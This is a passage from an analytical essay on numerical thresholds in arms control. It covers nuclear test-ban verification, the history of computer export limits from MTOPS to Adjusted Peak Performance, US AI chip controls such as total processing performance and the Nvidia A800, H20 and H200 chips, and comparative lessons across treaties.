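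A limit of zero avoids the problem of estimating yield that arose under the 150-kiloton limit, because any confirmed nuclear explosion is a breach. North Korea's first test, in 2006, released less than a kiloton, but the treaty's monitoring network detected it, and no one needed to argue about whether it had passed a threshold. The network now detects explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere in the world, and smaller ones in some regions.

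Below that level, a zero limit is harder to verify than the 150-kiloton limit was. Breaking the 150-kiloton limit took a very large explosion, so the dispute was over the size of an event that everybody had detected, whereas a violation of a zero limit can be too small for outsiders to detect. A state can fire such an experiment inside a steel vessel in a tunnel, which keeps in the radioactive gas and most of the shock. Satellite images may show trucks, cables and fresh excavation, but subcritical experiments, which the United States conducts underground in Nevada, need the same things. "Zero", like "fully automated", is easy to state but hard for an outsider to distinguish from cases very close to it.

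### The charges against Russia and China

In May 2019 General Robert Ashley, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. The agency soon said more firmly that Russia had conducted tests that created nuclear yield. Russia denied it. In later reports, the State Department repeated the charge but admitted that the United States did not know how many such experiments, if any, Russia had carried out in a given year. The department published no supporting data, so other governments could judge the charge only by how much they trusted American intelligence, as with the 9M729 missile.

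The 2020 report also raised concerns about China, citing heavy activity at its Lop Nor test site, the use of containment chambers, and interruptions in data from monitoring stations. These observations are consistent with both forbidden and permitted experiments.

The United States made a much more specific claim in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling to hide its activities. China rejected the accusation. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, then cited a magnitude 2.75 signal that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded about 720 km from Lop Nor.

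The organisation that runs the monitoring network said that this station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that they were far below the level at which it could identify a nuclear test with confidence. If the Kazakhstan formula held at such small sizes, a magnitude of 2.75 would mean an explosion of roughly 5 tons in solid rock, or about 400 tons in a cavity that weakened the signal by a factor of 70. The formula comes from far larger explosions and could be wrong here by several times. Even so, the signal supports a yield in the hundreds of tons only if someone had muffled the explosion almost as well as the Mississippi experiment did. It would also fit a small conventional blast or a minor tremor.

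An inspection might settle such a question, and the CTBT allows one if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree. But inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications were missing at the time of the charge, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which had withdrawn its own in November 2023. Until then, each government judges the evidence by its own standard of proof. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. If that means matching what Washington believes Russia and China do in secret, an unresolved doubt about a few tons of explosive yield could become the reason the United States ends the moratorium it has kept since 1992.

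## Computer performance limits in export controls

A country that has stopped testing nuclear weapons can keep studying them on a computer if it has data from its earlier tests. This is one reason Western governments have limited exports of fast computers since the Cold War. They based the limits on arithmetic speed, and computers on the market soon exceeded every limit they set. In 1996 a civilian buyer in China needed an American licence for a computer faster than 7,000 million operations per second. By 2002 the threshold was 190,000 million.

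### Why officials chose speed

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 report to the US Congress, explains that military laboratories use fast computers to design weapons, simulate nuclear explosions, model battles and run command systems. Simulations can also replace some nuclear tests, which makes weapons work easier to hide. The limit was therefore meant to cover computers that would give an adversary real help with weapons or other military work.

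Nobody can tell from the hardware what its owner will calculate. In the 1990s, weather forecasting needed about the same speed as calculating how a blast would affect an underground bunker. Officials used *peak speed* as the proxy, meaning the most arithmetic a machine could do in a second if no part of it ever had to wait. Speed matters because a simulation that takes one day on a fast machine takes about 100 days on one a hundredth as fast, which is too slow for a designer who wants to compare many versions. An exporter can also calculate peak speed from the manufacturer's specifications, without running a test or knowing the customer's software.

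Other measures would have been more realistic but harder to apply. From 1999 on, people suggested counting a computer's processors, or including the speed of its memory and of the links between processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), every alternative was hard to define or required manufacturers to disclose more trade secrets.

A computer's speed was only a loose guide to the danger it posed. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. The designers of the F-22, America's most advanced fighter at the time, used a Cray supercomputer with about a quarter of the power of the mass-produced Pentium systems available by around 2000. To simulate a nuclear explosion, a country needs a supercomputer as well as specialised software and data from real tests, which the nuclear powers guard closely.

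The limit also depended on agreement among the countries that made the machines. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Sales to the Soviet bloc already came under CoCom, a committee of Western governments that could block a member's export. In 1993 the United States raised its limit under the Japanese agreement to 2,000 million operations per second. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. CoCom ended in 1994. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, one member may sell a machine that another has refused to supply.

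### Composite Theoretical Performance

For more than a decade, governments rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A machine that could in theory perform two billion operations a second had a CTP of about 2,000 MTOPS.

The formula gave more credit for operations on longer numbers, which carry more precision. Computers store numbers as strings of binary digits, or *bits*, and scientific work usually needs 64 bits per number. CTP multiplied each processor's speed by a weight that depended on this length:

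weight = 1/3 + (number of bits ÷ 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted as one full operation, an operation on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds, and an operation on 16-bit numbers as half. The exporter then combined the scores of all the processors, using further rules for how they worked together.

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2, which included South America and South Korea, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered countries where Washington saw a risk of weapons proliferation or diversion, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. A Tier 3 buyer needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military use and above 7,000 for any use. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy no computers.

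The table follows the limit for Tier 3 countries from 1996 on, since most of the argument was about them.

| Date | Limit | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | All exports |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | All exports |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS military; 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS military; 12,300 civilian | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS civilian | Tier 3 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers |
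| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new formula) | Tier 3, all buyers |
| July 2025 | 70 weighted teraflops | Common list, as Hong Kong applies it |

### How ordinary computers caught up

McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, a Chinese army office would have needed a licence for any of them. The limit reportedly rose to 190,000 MTOPS after Intel introduced its Itanium chip. One Itanium ran at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000, so the new limit let firms sell that server to China without a licence.

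The Bureau of Export Administration (2000), then the Commerce Department's export office, raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS to keep up with the market. It explained that computers up to that speed were so widely available that the figure was "a realistic and enforceable control level". It also dropped the separate limits for military and civilian buyers. Those limits had differed on the assumption that eight-processor machines were harder to buy or assemble than four-processor ones, which was no longer true.

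The government had promised in 1999 to review the limits every six months, but a defence law that Congress passed in November 1997 slowed the process. It required the president to justify each increase in a report and then wait six months before one of the key thresholds could change. The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, doubling about every 15 months. At that pace, computers became about a third faster during a six-month wait. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

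Frequent changes also led to mistakes. In 2006, a rule on licences for countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism still contained a figure of 500 MTOPS, because officials had overlooked it each time they raised the main limits.

Clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers networked to work on one calculation, caused a deeper problem than faster chips. Each machine may fall well below the limit while the cluster exceeds it many times over, and a buyer can order the parts separately. In December 1999 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that clusters eroded the government's ability to restrict high-performance computing even if it could control the largest single machines. By 2006 China had clusters of commodity parts on the Top500, the list of the world's fastest computers.

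Governments could not easily check what happened to a computer after it was sold. Russia acquired 16 IBM computers despite American refusals and installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre in the same town only after two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army, which later returned it. A 1997 American law required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to a Tier 3 country. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 visits, some to machines that had since become too slow to be subject to controls.

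### Which military uses did each level protect?

In a 1995 Stanford University project for the Commerce and Defense departments, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart studied the limits and concluded that MTOPS was a poor benchmark. They wanted officials, in the short term, to base the limits on the speeds that important military applications needed, and to accept that some technology could not be controlled.

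Their work and its 1998 sequel gave the computer speeds needed for particular military tasks. Comparing those speeds with the export limits shows when the United States stopped requiring a licence for a machine that could do each task. The dates below apply to all Tier 3 buyers, including armed forces.

| Military use | Speed (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike aircraft design; some anti-submarine sensors | 4,000–6,000 | February 2000 |
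| Simulating nuclear blasts | 10,457–21,125 | October 2000 |
| Submarine design | From 21,125 | October 2000 |
| Automatic target recognition | From 24,000 | October 2000 |
| Three-dimensional modelling and shock physics for nuclear weapons | 46,000–76,000 | January 2001 |
| Processing signals from towed sonar arrays | From 120,000 | March 2002 |

By March 2002, the limit for China and Russia exceeded the minimum speed for every use on the list, so it no longer kept computers of those speeds from buyers outside Tier 4. Buyers still needed the right software and data, and separate rules on weapons work still applied.

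Congress had asked its audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine how the administration justified the increases. The GAO found that officials had based them on what buyers could already get elsewhere, without saying which national security interests they were protecting at each level, which military applications they wanted to control, or how best to control them. Neither the law nor the regulations defined "widely available" or "controllable", the two terms those decisions depended on.

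Once officials set each limit by what they could still control, the limits mainly reflected the computer market and no longer measured military danger. Wide availability is a sound reason to raise a limit, because a limit below the performance of computers sold in every shop protects nothing. But it does not show that the new limit keeps anything dangerous out of reach.

The most critical members of Congress wanted tighter rules. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers had got around American controls, partly by clustering smaller machines, and that American officials had failed to monitor them. It recommended pre-export tests of how well computers could work in clusters and a yearly intelligence assessment of computer sales to China. It also wanted the United States to lower the limits if China did not accept checks on how it used the machines. The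 Clinton administration agreed that it needed to visit licensed computers in China, but thought visiting every one would be wasteful.

Computer makers opposed the limits, arguing that foreign rivals would make any sale that Washington blocked, then spend the profits on research and overtake American firms. They also said that a strong computer industry was a source of military strength, because the Pentagon by then bought much of its technology from ordinary companies. Senator Jon Kyl rejected this in the Senate, saying that the United States should not arm nations that threatened it. Trade figures suggest that the direct cost of the limits was small by the mid-2000s. McLoughlin and Fergusson found that China bought about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004, worth $780 million, while licence applications for sales of computer equipment, technology and software to China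 came to $35 million.

In 2000 and 2001 the GAO, the Defense Science Board and CSIS all recommended dropping MTOPS. The GAO pointed out that the measure ignored the speed of memory and of the connections inside a machine, on which real performance depends. The Defense Science Board thought controls on software would work better. CSIS concluded that no single measure could capture the performance of linked machines, and wanted to end computer controls altogether. In January 2001 President Clinton said he also favoured ending them but had to keep them because of the 1997 law. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's provisions.

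Supporters of MTOPS conceded its faults but argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none, because it gave exporters and officials one scale for every kind of computer. Nobody had produced a better measure that was also easy to apply, so the governments kept a numerical limit but changed the formula for calculating performance.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in April 2006. A review had found that CTP no longer distinguished the computers that mattered most to the American military from ordinary machines, mainly because it counted operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had gained special circuits that did many of these operations at once, mainly for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, counting them overstated the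 processors' scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The score of each processor is:

64-bit operations per clock cycle × clock cycles per second × weight

The weight is 0.9 for a *vector processor* and 0.3 for any other. The machine's APP is the sum of its processors' weighted speeds, in *weighted teraflops* (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second.

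A vector processor works on long rows of numbers at once, which suits many physical simulations. The regulations define it as having at least two units for such work and at least eight storage registers that each hold 64 or more numbers. Ordinary processors also handle several numbers at once, but their registers are much shorter. The two weights are, as the Bureau acknowledged, rough estimates of how the two types compared on typical scientific programs. Under these weights, a vector machine reaches the limit at a third of the raw speed of an ordinary one.

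Suppose a server has two ordinary processors, each with 64 cores. Each core can perform 32 operations on 64-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.5 billion cycles per second.

1. Each processor performs 64 × 32 = 2,048 operations per cycle.
2. At 2.5 billion cycles per second, that makes 5.12 trillion operations per second.
3. The weight of 0.3 reduces this to 1.54 WT.
4. The two processors together score about 3.07 WT.

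This server is ordinary by today's standards. Its performance is four times the limit of 0.75 WT that governments set in 2006, but less than a twentieth of the present limit of 70 WT.

The officials who chose the 0.75 WT threshold considered which computers the Defense and Energy departments used, what the government could realistically control, what Tier 3 countries could already build, and fairness between competing products. They set the threshold so high partly because of the Chinese clusters on the Top500. The new formula was better at separating special machines from common ones, but availability still determined the threshold.

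Officials converted many of the older, lower limits by finding a chip with about the same CTP score and calculating its APP. The limit of 6 MTOPS for sales to countries on the US terrorism list matched Intel's 386, a processor from the 1980s, and became 0.00001 WT. The regulations therefore required a licence for almost any computer sold to Iran, but required one for sales to China only if the computer was close to a supercomputer.

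To calculate APP, an exporter adds up processors that share memory, but not those that communicate only over a local network. If a laboratory links 1,000 of the servers in the example by an ordinary network, their combined score would be about 3,070 WT, or 44 times the limit. But under the rule each counts as a separate computer of 3.07 WT, and none needs a licence. This makes the formula workable for a seller, who may not know how a customer will connect the machines. It also leaves clusters outside the limit, which was the main complaint of the earlier critics. The common list does control some special equipment for linking computers at high speed, though it exempts standard network controllers.

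Regulators still use APP, although some accounts say they abandoned it in 2007. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the APP limit in a 2011 rule, following an agreement among Wassenaar members in December 2009, and again in September 2016, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Hong Kong's version of the common list, *Category 4—Computers*, last revised in July 2025, still contains the full formula and sets the limit at 70 WT for computers and 24 WT for the software and know-how to build them. The 70 WT limit is 93 times the 2006 limit. The European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) contains no change to the limit, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists lasers, cameras and temperature sensors among the revised entries, but not computers.

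### The first limits on AI chips

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, because including shorter ones exaggerated what a computer could do for weapons scientists. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding many numbers that don't need to be precise, so AI chips use 16 or even 8 bits. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, even if it is the fastest in the world at training AI.

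In October 2022 the United States set separate limits for such chips. The stated purpose was to keep China from using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, including work on nuclear weapons and autonomous systems. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these criteria:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more
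- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more

Multiplying by length counts a 16-bit operation as half a 32-bit one, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting performance at whichever length gives the most operations. CTP had used a similar but smaller adjustment. The second criterion dealt with clusters, because the chips that train a large model must constantly exchange results.

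The A100, then a leading AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives 4,992, slightly over the line, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for the Chinese market. It calculated as fast as the A100, but Nvidia had cut the speed of its links to 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both criteria, so the A800 did not need one. Nvidia later did the same with the H800, a version of its much faster H100.

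The H800 chips were legal and still very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, with engineering work to make up for the slower links. The limit on link speed made training more awkward, but for a skilled team the chip's arithmetic speed mattered more.

The 2022 rules also restricted sales of parts for supercomputers in China. They defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within about 1,200 cubic metres. Unlike APP, this measure includes every processor in the space, however the owner connects them. But to apply it, an exporter has to know about the customer's whole installation.

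### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later, in October 2023, the Bureau dropped the criterion for links between chips but kept the measure of arithmetic, which it named *total processing performance* (TPP). Exports of the A800 and H800 now needed licences because the chips' arithmetic performance was already above 4,800.

With only that change, a manufacturer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and let the buyer recombine them. The Bureau therefore added a second measure, *performance density*, which is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced manufacturing processes. A small chip with a high density is as advanced as a big one, but a buyer needs more of the small chips.

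| TPP | Performance density | Rule for data-centre chips sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Licence, or notice to the government first |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence, or notice to the government first |

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, and would still need a licence under the second row. If it cut the design into four, each would have a TPP of 1,248, below every threshold in the table. A buyer would then need four times as many chips, and connecting them would lose some speed. The density measure therefore discourages splitting but does not prevent it.

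Nvidia again designed a product for the new limits. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It was far slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but it had faster memory. TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters greatly for running a finished model because the model spends much of its time fetching stored numbers. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because of the speed of its memory and its links. That summer it reversed course and said it would grant licences.

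| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links between chips (GB per second) | Density | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Below the 2022 line; licence from 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Below the 2023 lines; licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Far above the 2023 lines; open to case-by-case approval from January 2026 |

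Nvidia broke no law with the A800 or the H20. Its customers wanted as much performance as the rules allowed, and its engineers could design up to an exact published limit. The makers of Chinese and Israeli drones had done much the same when they listed payloads just under the missile regime's 500 kg threshold. A vaguer rule would have been harder to design around, but under it neither Nvidia nor its customers could have known in advance which sales were legal.

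### Memory, country tiers and the H200

In December 2024 the government published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which extended the controls to the high-speed memory that AI chips use and set a limit on its speed per square millimetre.

A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) went much further, sorting countries into tiers, as the computer rules of 1996 had done, and restricting chip sales to most of the world. It also covered the *weights* of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, with a threshold based on the amount of computing used to train them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, marks it as defunct.

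Others moved towards controlling chips as well as computers. In November 2025 the European Union added entries for certain integrated circuits and for computers that contain them. Under such a rule, a computer can need a licence because of one component, whatever its APP.

The United States then loosened its controls on sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Bureau began considering applications for sales to China case by case if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that the seller met conditions on supply to American customers and on testing. The H200 is below both limits. Its TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20, which had needed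 a special licence nine months earlier.

The 2023 limits still determined when a seller had to apply, and the new figures indicated which applications might be approved. The computer limits of the 1990s had mostly risen because chips became common, but this time no Chinese firm was yet selling a comparable chip in large numbers. The administration argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long made a similar case, and computer makers had made much the same argument to Congress around 2000. Critics answered that the H200 would give Chinese laboratories computing power, which was what they lacked most.

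Washington has changed its chip rules in every year since 2022, so an exporter has to check the figures in force before each sale.

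## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the cases and adds the Biological Weapons Convention, which sets no quantities, as a contrast.

| Case | Concept | Proxy | Number | Who set it | How it can change | Main dispute | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Enough for a bomb | Weight of nuclear material | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | IAEA, with expert advice | Agency decision | Whether the values are too high | In use, unchanged since the 1970s |
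| Breakout time | Closeness to a bomb | Time to enrich one SQ | One year (2015 goal) | American negotiators | Any government can recalculate | Assumptions; what it shows about intent | No reliable estimate for Iran since June 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapon | Purpose; schedules for inspection | 100 g to 200 tonnes for declarations | Treaty negotiators | Amendment, or a shortcut for technical changes | Width of the lists; law enforcement | In force |
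| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapon | Purpose | None | Treaty negotiators | Amendment | Whether to inspect | In force, without inspections |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Nuclear-capable missile | Range and payload | 300 km; 500 kg | Seven governments | Consensus of 35 members | Drones | In use; Washington exempts many drones |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missile | Range, mostly as tested | 500–5,500 km | United States, Soviet Union | Agreement of the parties | Range of the 9M729 | Ended 2019 |
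| ABM Treaty | Nationwide missile defence | Features of tests | None until 1997; then 5 km/s and 3,500 km | United States, Soviet Union | Agreement of the parties | "In an ABM mode" | Ended 2002; 1997 numbers never took effect |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Large weapon tests | Explosive yield | 150 kilotons | United States, Soviet Union | Agreement of the parties | Size of Soviet tests | In force; neither side has tested since 1992 |
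| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Any nuclear test | Nuclear explosion | Zero | Treaty negotiators | Amendment | Very small tests | Not in force |
| Computer limits | Dangerous computer | Arithmetic speed | 195 MTOPS (1992); 70 WT (2025) | Supplier states; Washington | Consensus list; national rules | Whether speed tracks danger | In use |
| AI chip limits | Chips useful to China's armed forces | Arithmetic, density, memory speed | TPP of 4,800 (2022) | Washington | National rule | Redesigned chips; sales to China | Revised every year since 2022 |

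### Counting what outsiders could see

Most of the proxies are only indirectly related to the concept they stand for. Stored plutonium has not been made into a bomb, and a fast computer may be used only for weather forecasting. Governments could have tried to limit something closer to the concept, such as the shaping of bomb cores, or the software and test data that weapons simulations need. They usually chose things that are large, slow to make or sold with paperwork, because outsiders could count them before anyone had a weapon.

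*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses nuclear material to illustrate the difference. The plants that make it are big, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do quickly at any of its military bases and pass off as work on ordinary explosives. Banning only that last step would come closer to the concept, but inspectors would need access to far more places.

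Their model shows why slowness matters. One state promises not to arm and another watches it from outside, without inspectors. In each period a cheat finishes its weapon with probability λ, and the watcher detects the effort with probability τ. The promise can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total benefit of the deal, and so the most the cheat can lose. G is what the weapon is worth to the cheat compared with being punished, k is what the cheat gives up to do one period's work, and δ is a discount for waiting. Suppose δ is close to 1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If the cheat has a 10% chance of finishing in each period, the watcher needs a detection rate of at least 33%, which rises to 88% if the chance of finishing doubles to 20%.

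The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of battleships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build in the open, so governments trusted their spies to notice a new hull. The same powers also discussed limits on air and land forces but agreed on none, because a factory for airliners could soon make bombers and a conscript army could expand almost overnight.

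Inspections raise the chance of detection, but they also reveal things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of openness satisfies both conditions. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. Iran has similarly complained that inspectors' findings prepared the way for air strikes.

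Well-designed inspections can sometimes ease the trade-off. American negotiators on the INF Treaty first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They settled on access to one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about other missiles.

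The ABM, INF and test-ban negotiators measured a later step, flights and explosions, which rivals could track from abroad. But a test comes after designers have done most of their work, and a state may be able to do without one. Moscow raised this objection to the word "demonstrated" in the ABM talks.

### Why chemistry got inspectors and biology did not

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* sorts technologies by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see. The study covers 24 technologies, some in more than one period.

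| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various checks | Warships, aircraft, cruise missiles: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons: no agreement; biotechnology since 1953: agreement without inspections |

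The pattern fits the cases fairly well, though Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves and knew how the talks had ended. Their explanation of the first limits on long-range missiles also differs from that of Coe and Vaynman, who credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962 but could not tell the space programme from the military one. By 1971 it could, because the army had moved its missiles into silos while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. Better satellites and this clearer difference between the programmes probably both mattered, since satellites also had to find the silos.

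The pattern does not explain the difference between chemistry and biology. Vaynman and Volpe score both technologies as having few military uses and many civilian ones, yet put them in different categories. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists, declarations and inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no lists, declarations or inspectors.

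A weight limit suits chemical weapons better than biological ones, partly for physical reasons. A stock of nerve agent doesn't grow unless somebody makes more. A bacterium that divides every half hour could, with unlimited food, produce about 280 trillion descendants in a day, so a limit in grams would give hardly any warning. Daley also notes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

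Politics explains the rest of the difference. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his officials saw little military use for them, so inspections seemed less important when the Biological Weapons Convention was negotiated. The Soviet Union then ran a vast secret programme in breach of it. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the effort collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley lists disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls among the reasons. An undeclared plant making a scheduled chemical breaks a reporting rule as well as the ban, so inspectors have a specific violation to look for. The biological treaty has no such rule, so an accuser must prove a plant's purpose.

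### How the numbers aged

The physical measures used in these thresholds have remained valid. A kiloton is the same amount of energy as in 1974, and the methods for measuring it have improved. The distance that a missile must cover in Korea has not changed either. But assumptions about what weapon builders can do become outdated. The IAEA's 8 kg and the missile regime's 500 kg both assumed a crude early design, so they miss a growing number of dangerous cases as knowledge of weapons design spreads.

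Numbers tied to a commercial market go out of date much faster. The limits on computer performance rose with the market, and by 2002 they exceeded what was needed for every military use that had justified them. Even under the later formula, the limit has doubled about every three years since 2006.

Budgets keep other thresholds in place. According to slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), which call the significant quantities "overly generous", the IAEA's verification budget rose from about $70 million in 1984 to $160 million in 2019, while the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under its inspection grew from 20 tonnes to 420. The budget per tonne fell from $3.5 million to under $0.4 million, before adjusting for inflation. This is a crude measure, because one large store is cheaper to inspect than many small ones. But an agency whose budget grows much more slowly than the material it inspects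 has little reason to adopt a lower threshold that requires more visits.

The legal procedure for revising a threshold explains surprisingly little about how readily it changes. The significant quantities can be changed without a treaty amendment but have stood for about half a century, while the chemical convention's members changed a schedule within two years of the poisoning that prompted them to act. Who gains or loses from a revision seems to matter more. Computer makers gained from every increase in the export limits and lobbied for the increases, whereas a lower significant quantity would burden the governments that approved it. Most revisions loosened a limit. The main exceptions followed an attack, as with Novichok, or an obvious evasion, as with Nvidia's A800.

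A limit can also become outdated because the object it covers changes. Vaynman and Volpe classify drones as easy to distinguish from civilian aircraft until 2006 and hard to distinguish afterwards. The missile regime's rule for drones dates from the earlier period.

### Does a broad ban outlast a bare number?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a general ban supported by specific lists lasts longer than lists or numbers alone. Its lists did not include the agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny, but the ban still covered it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar structure, and even the missile regime backs its two numerical limits with a rule about the buyer's intentions. The computer limits had much less of a general rule behind them, and governments kept them in force by raising them until they no longer marked what they had originally marked.

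The ABM Treaty is a counterexample. It banned nationwide missile defence in general terms, backed by detailed rules and agreed statements, and it ended because one party came to want such a defence. A general ban protects a treaty against new inventions and clever designs, but it cannot keep a party in the treaty once that party no longer shares its aim. The Biological Weapons Convention has outlived both the ABM and INF treaties, but one of its leading members violated it on a huge scale for much of that time.

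Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that states at war have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Simple rules are easier for both sides to follow. For example, Germany and Britain spared each other's cities at the start of the Second World War, until German crews bombed London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain retaliated. Lamberth and Scharre accept that the American–Soviet treaties are exceptions, since they worked for years with complicated numerical limits, between two parties in peacetime. They also conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of modest military value. That weakens the case that complete bans work better in themselves, because states may find it easier to agree to a complete ban on weapons they do not much want.

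### Do producers build up to the line?

Nvidia and the drone makers designed their products to fall just under the limit. Russia may have done the same with the 9M729 missile, if its declared range was true, and the Soviet Union may have done so with its nuclear tests near 150 kilotons. In each case the limit was public and exact, the producer gained from every extra unit of the quantity the rule measured, and its engineers controlled that quantity.

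The claim does not hold where those conditions are not met. Nobody has shown that a state planned a diversion to stay under 8 kg, or that Navalny's attackers chose their agent because it was not on the schedules. Computer makers in the 1990s exceeded the limits mostly because ordinary customers wanted faster machines. A ban based on purpose has no number to design around, though a state can still hide its purpose.

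A limit can be useful even if states or companies build right up to it. The 150-kiloton ceiling stopped tests of a megaton or more, and Nvidia's customers in China had to work around the A800's slower links. A limit's value depends on how much danger remains just below it, which was considerable for the A800 and much less for nuclear tests.

### Three kinds of dispute

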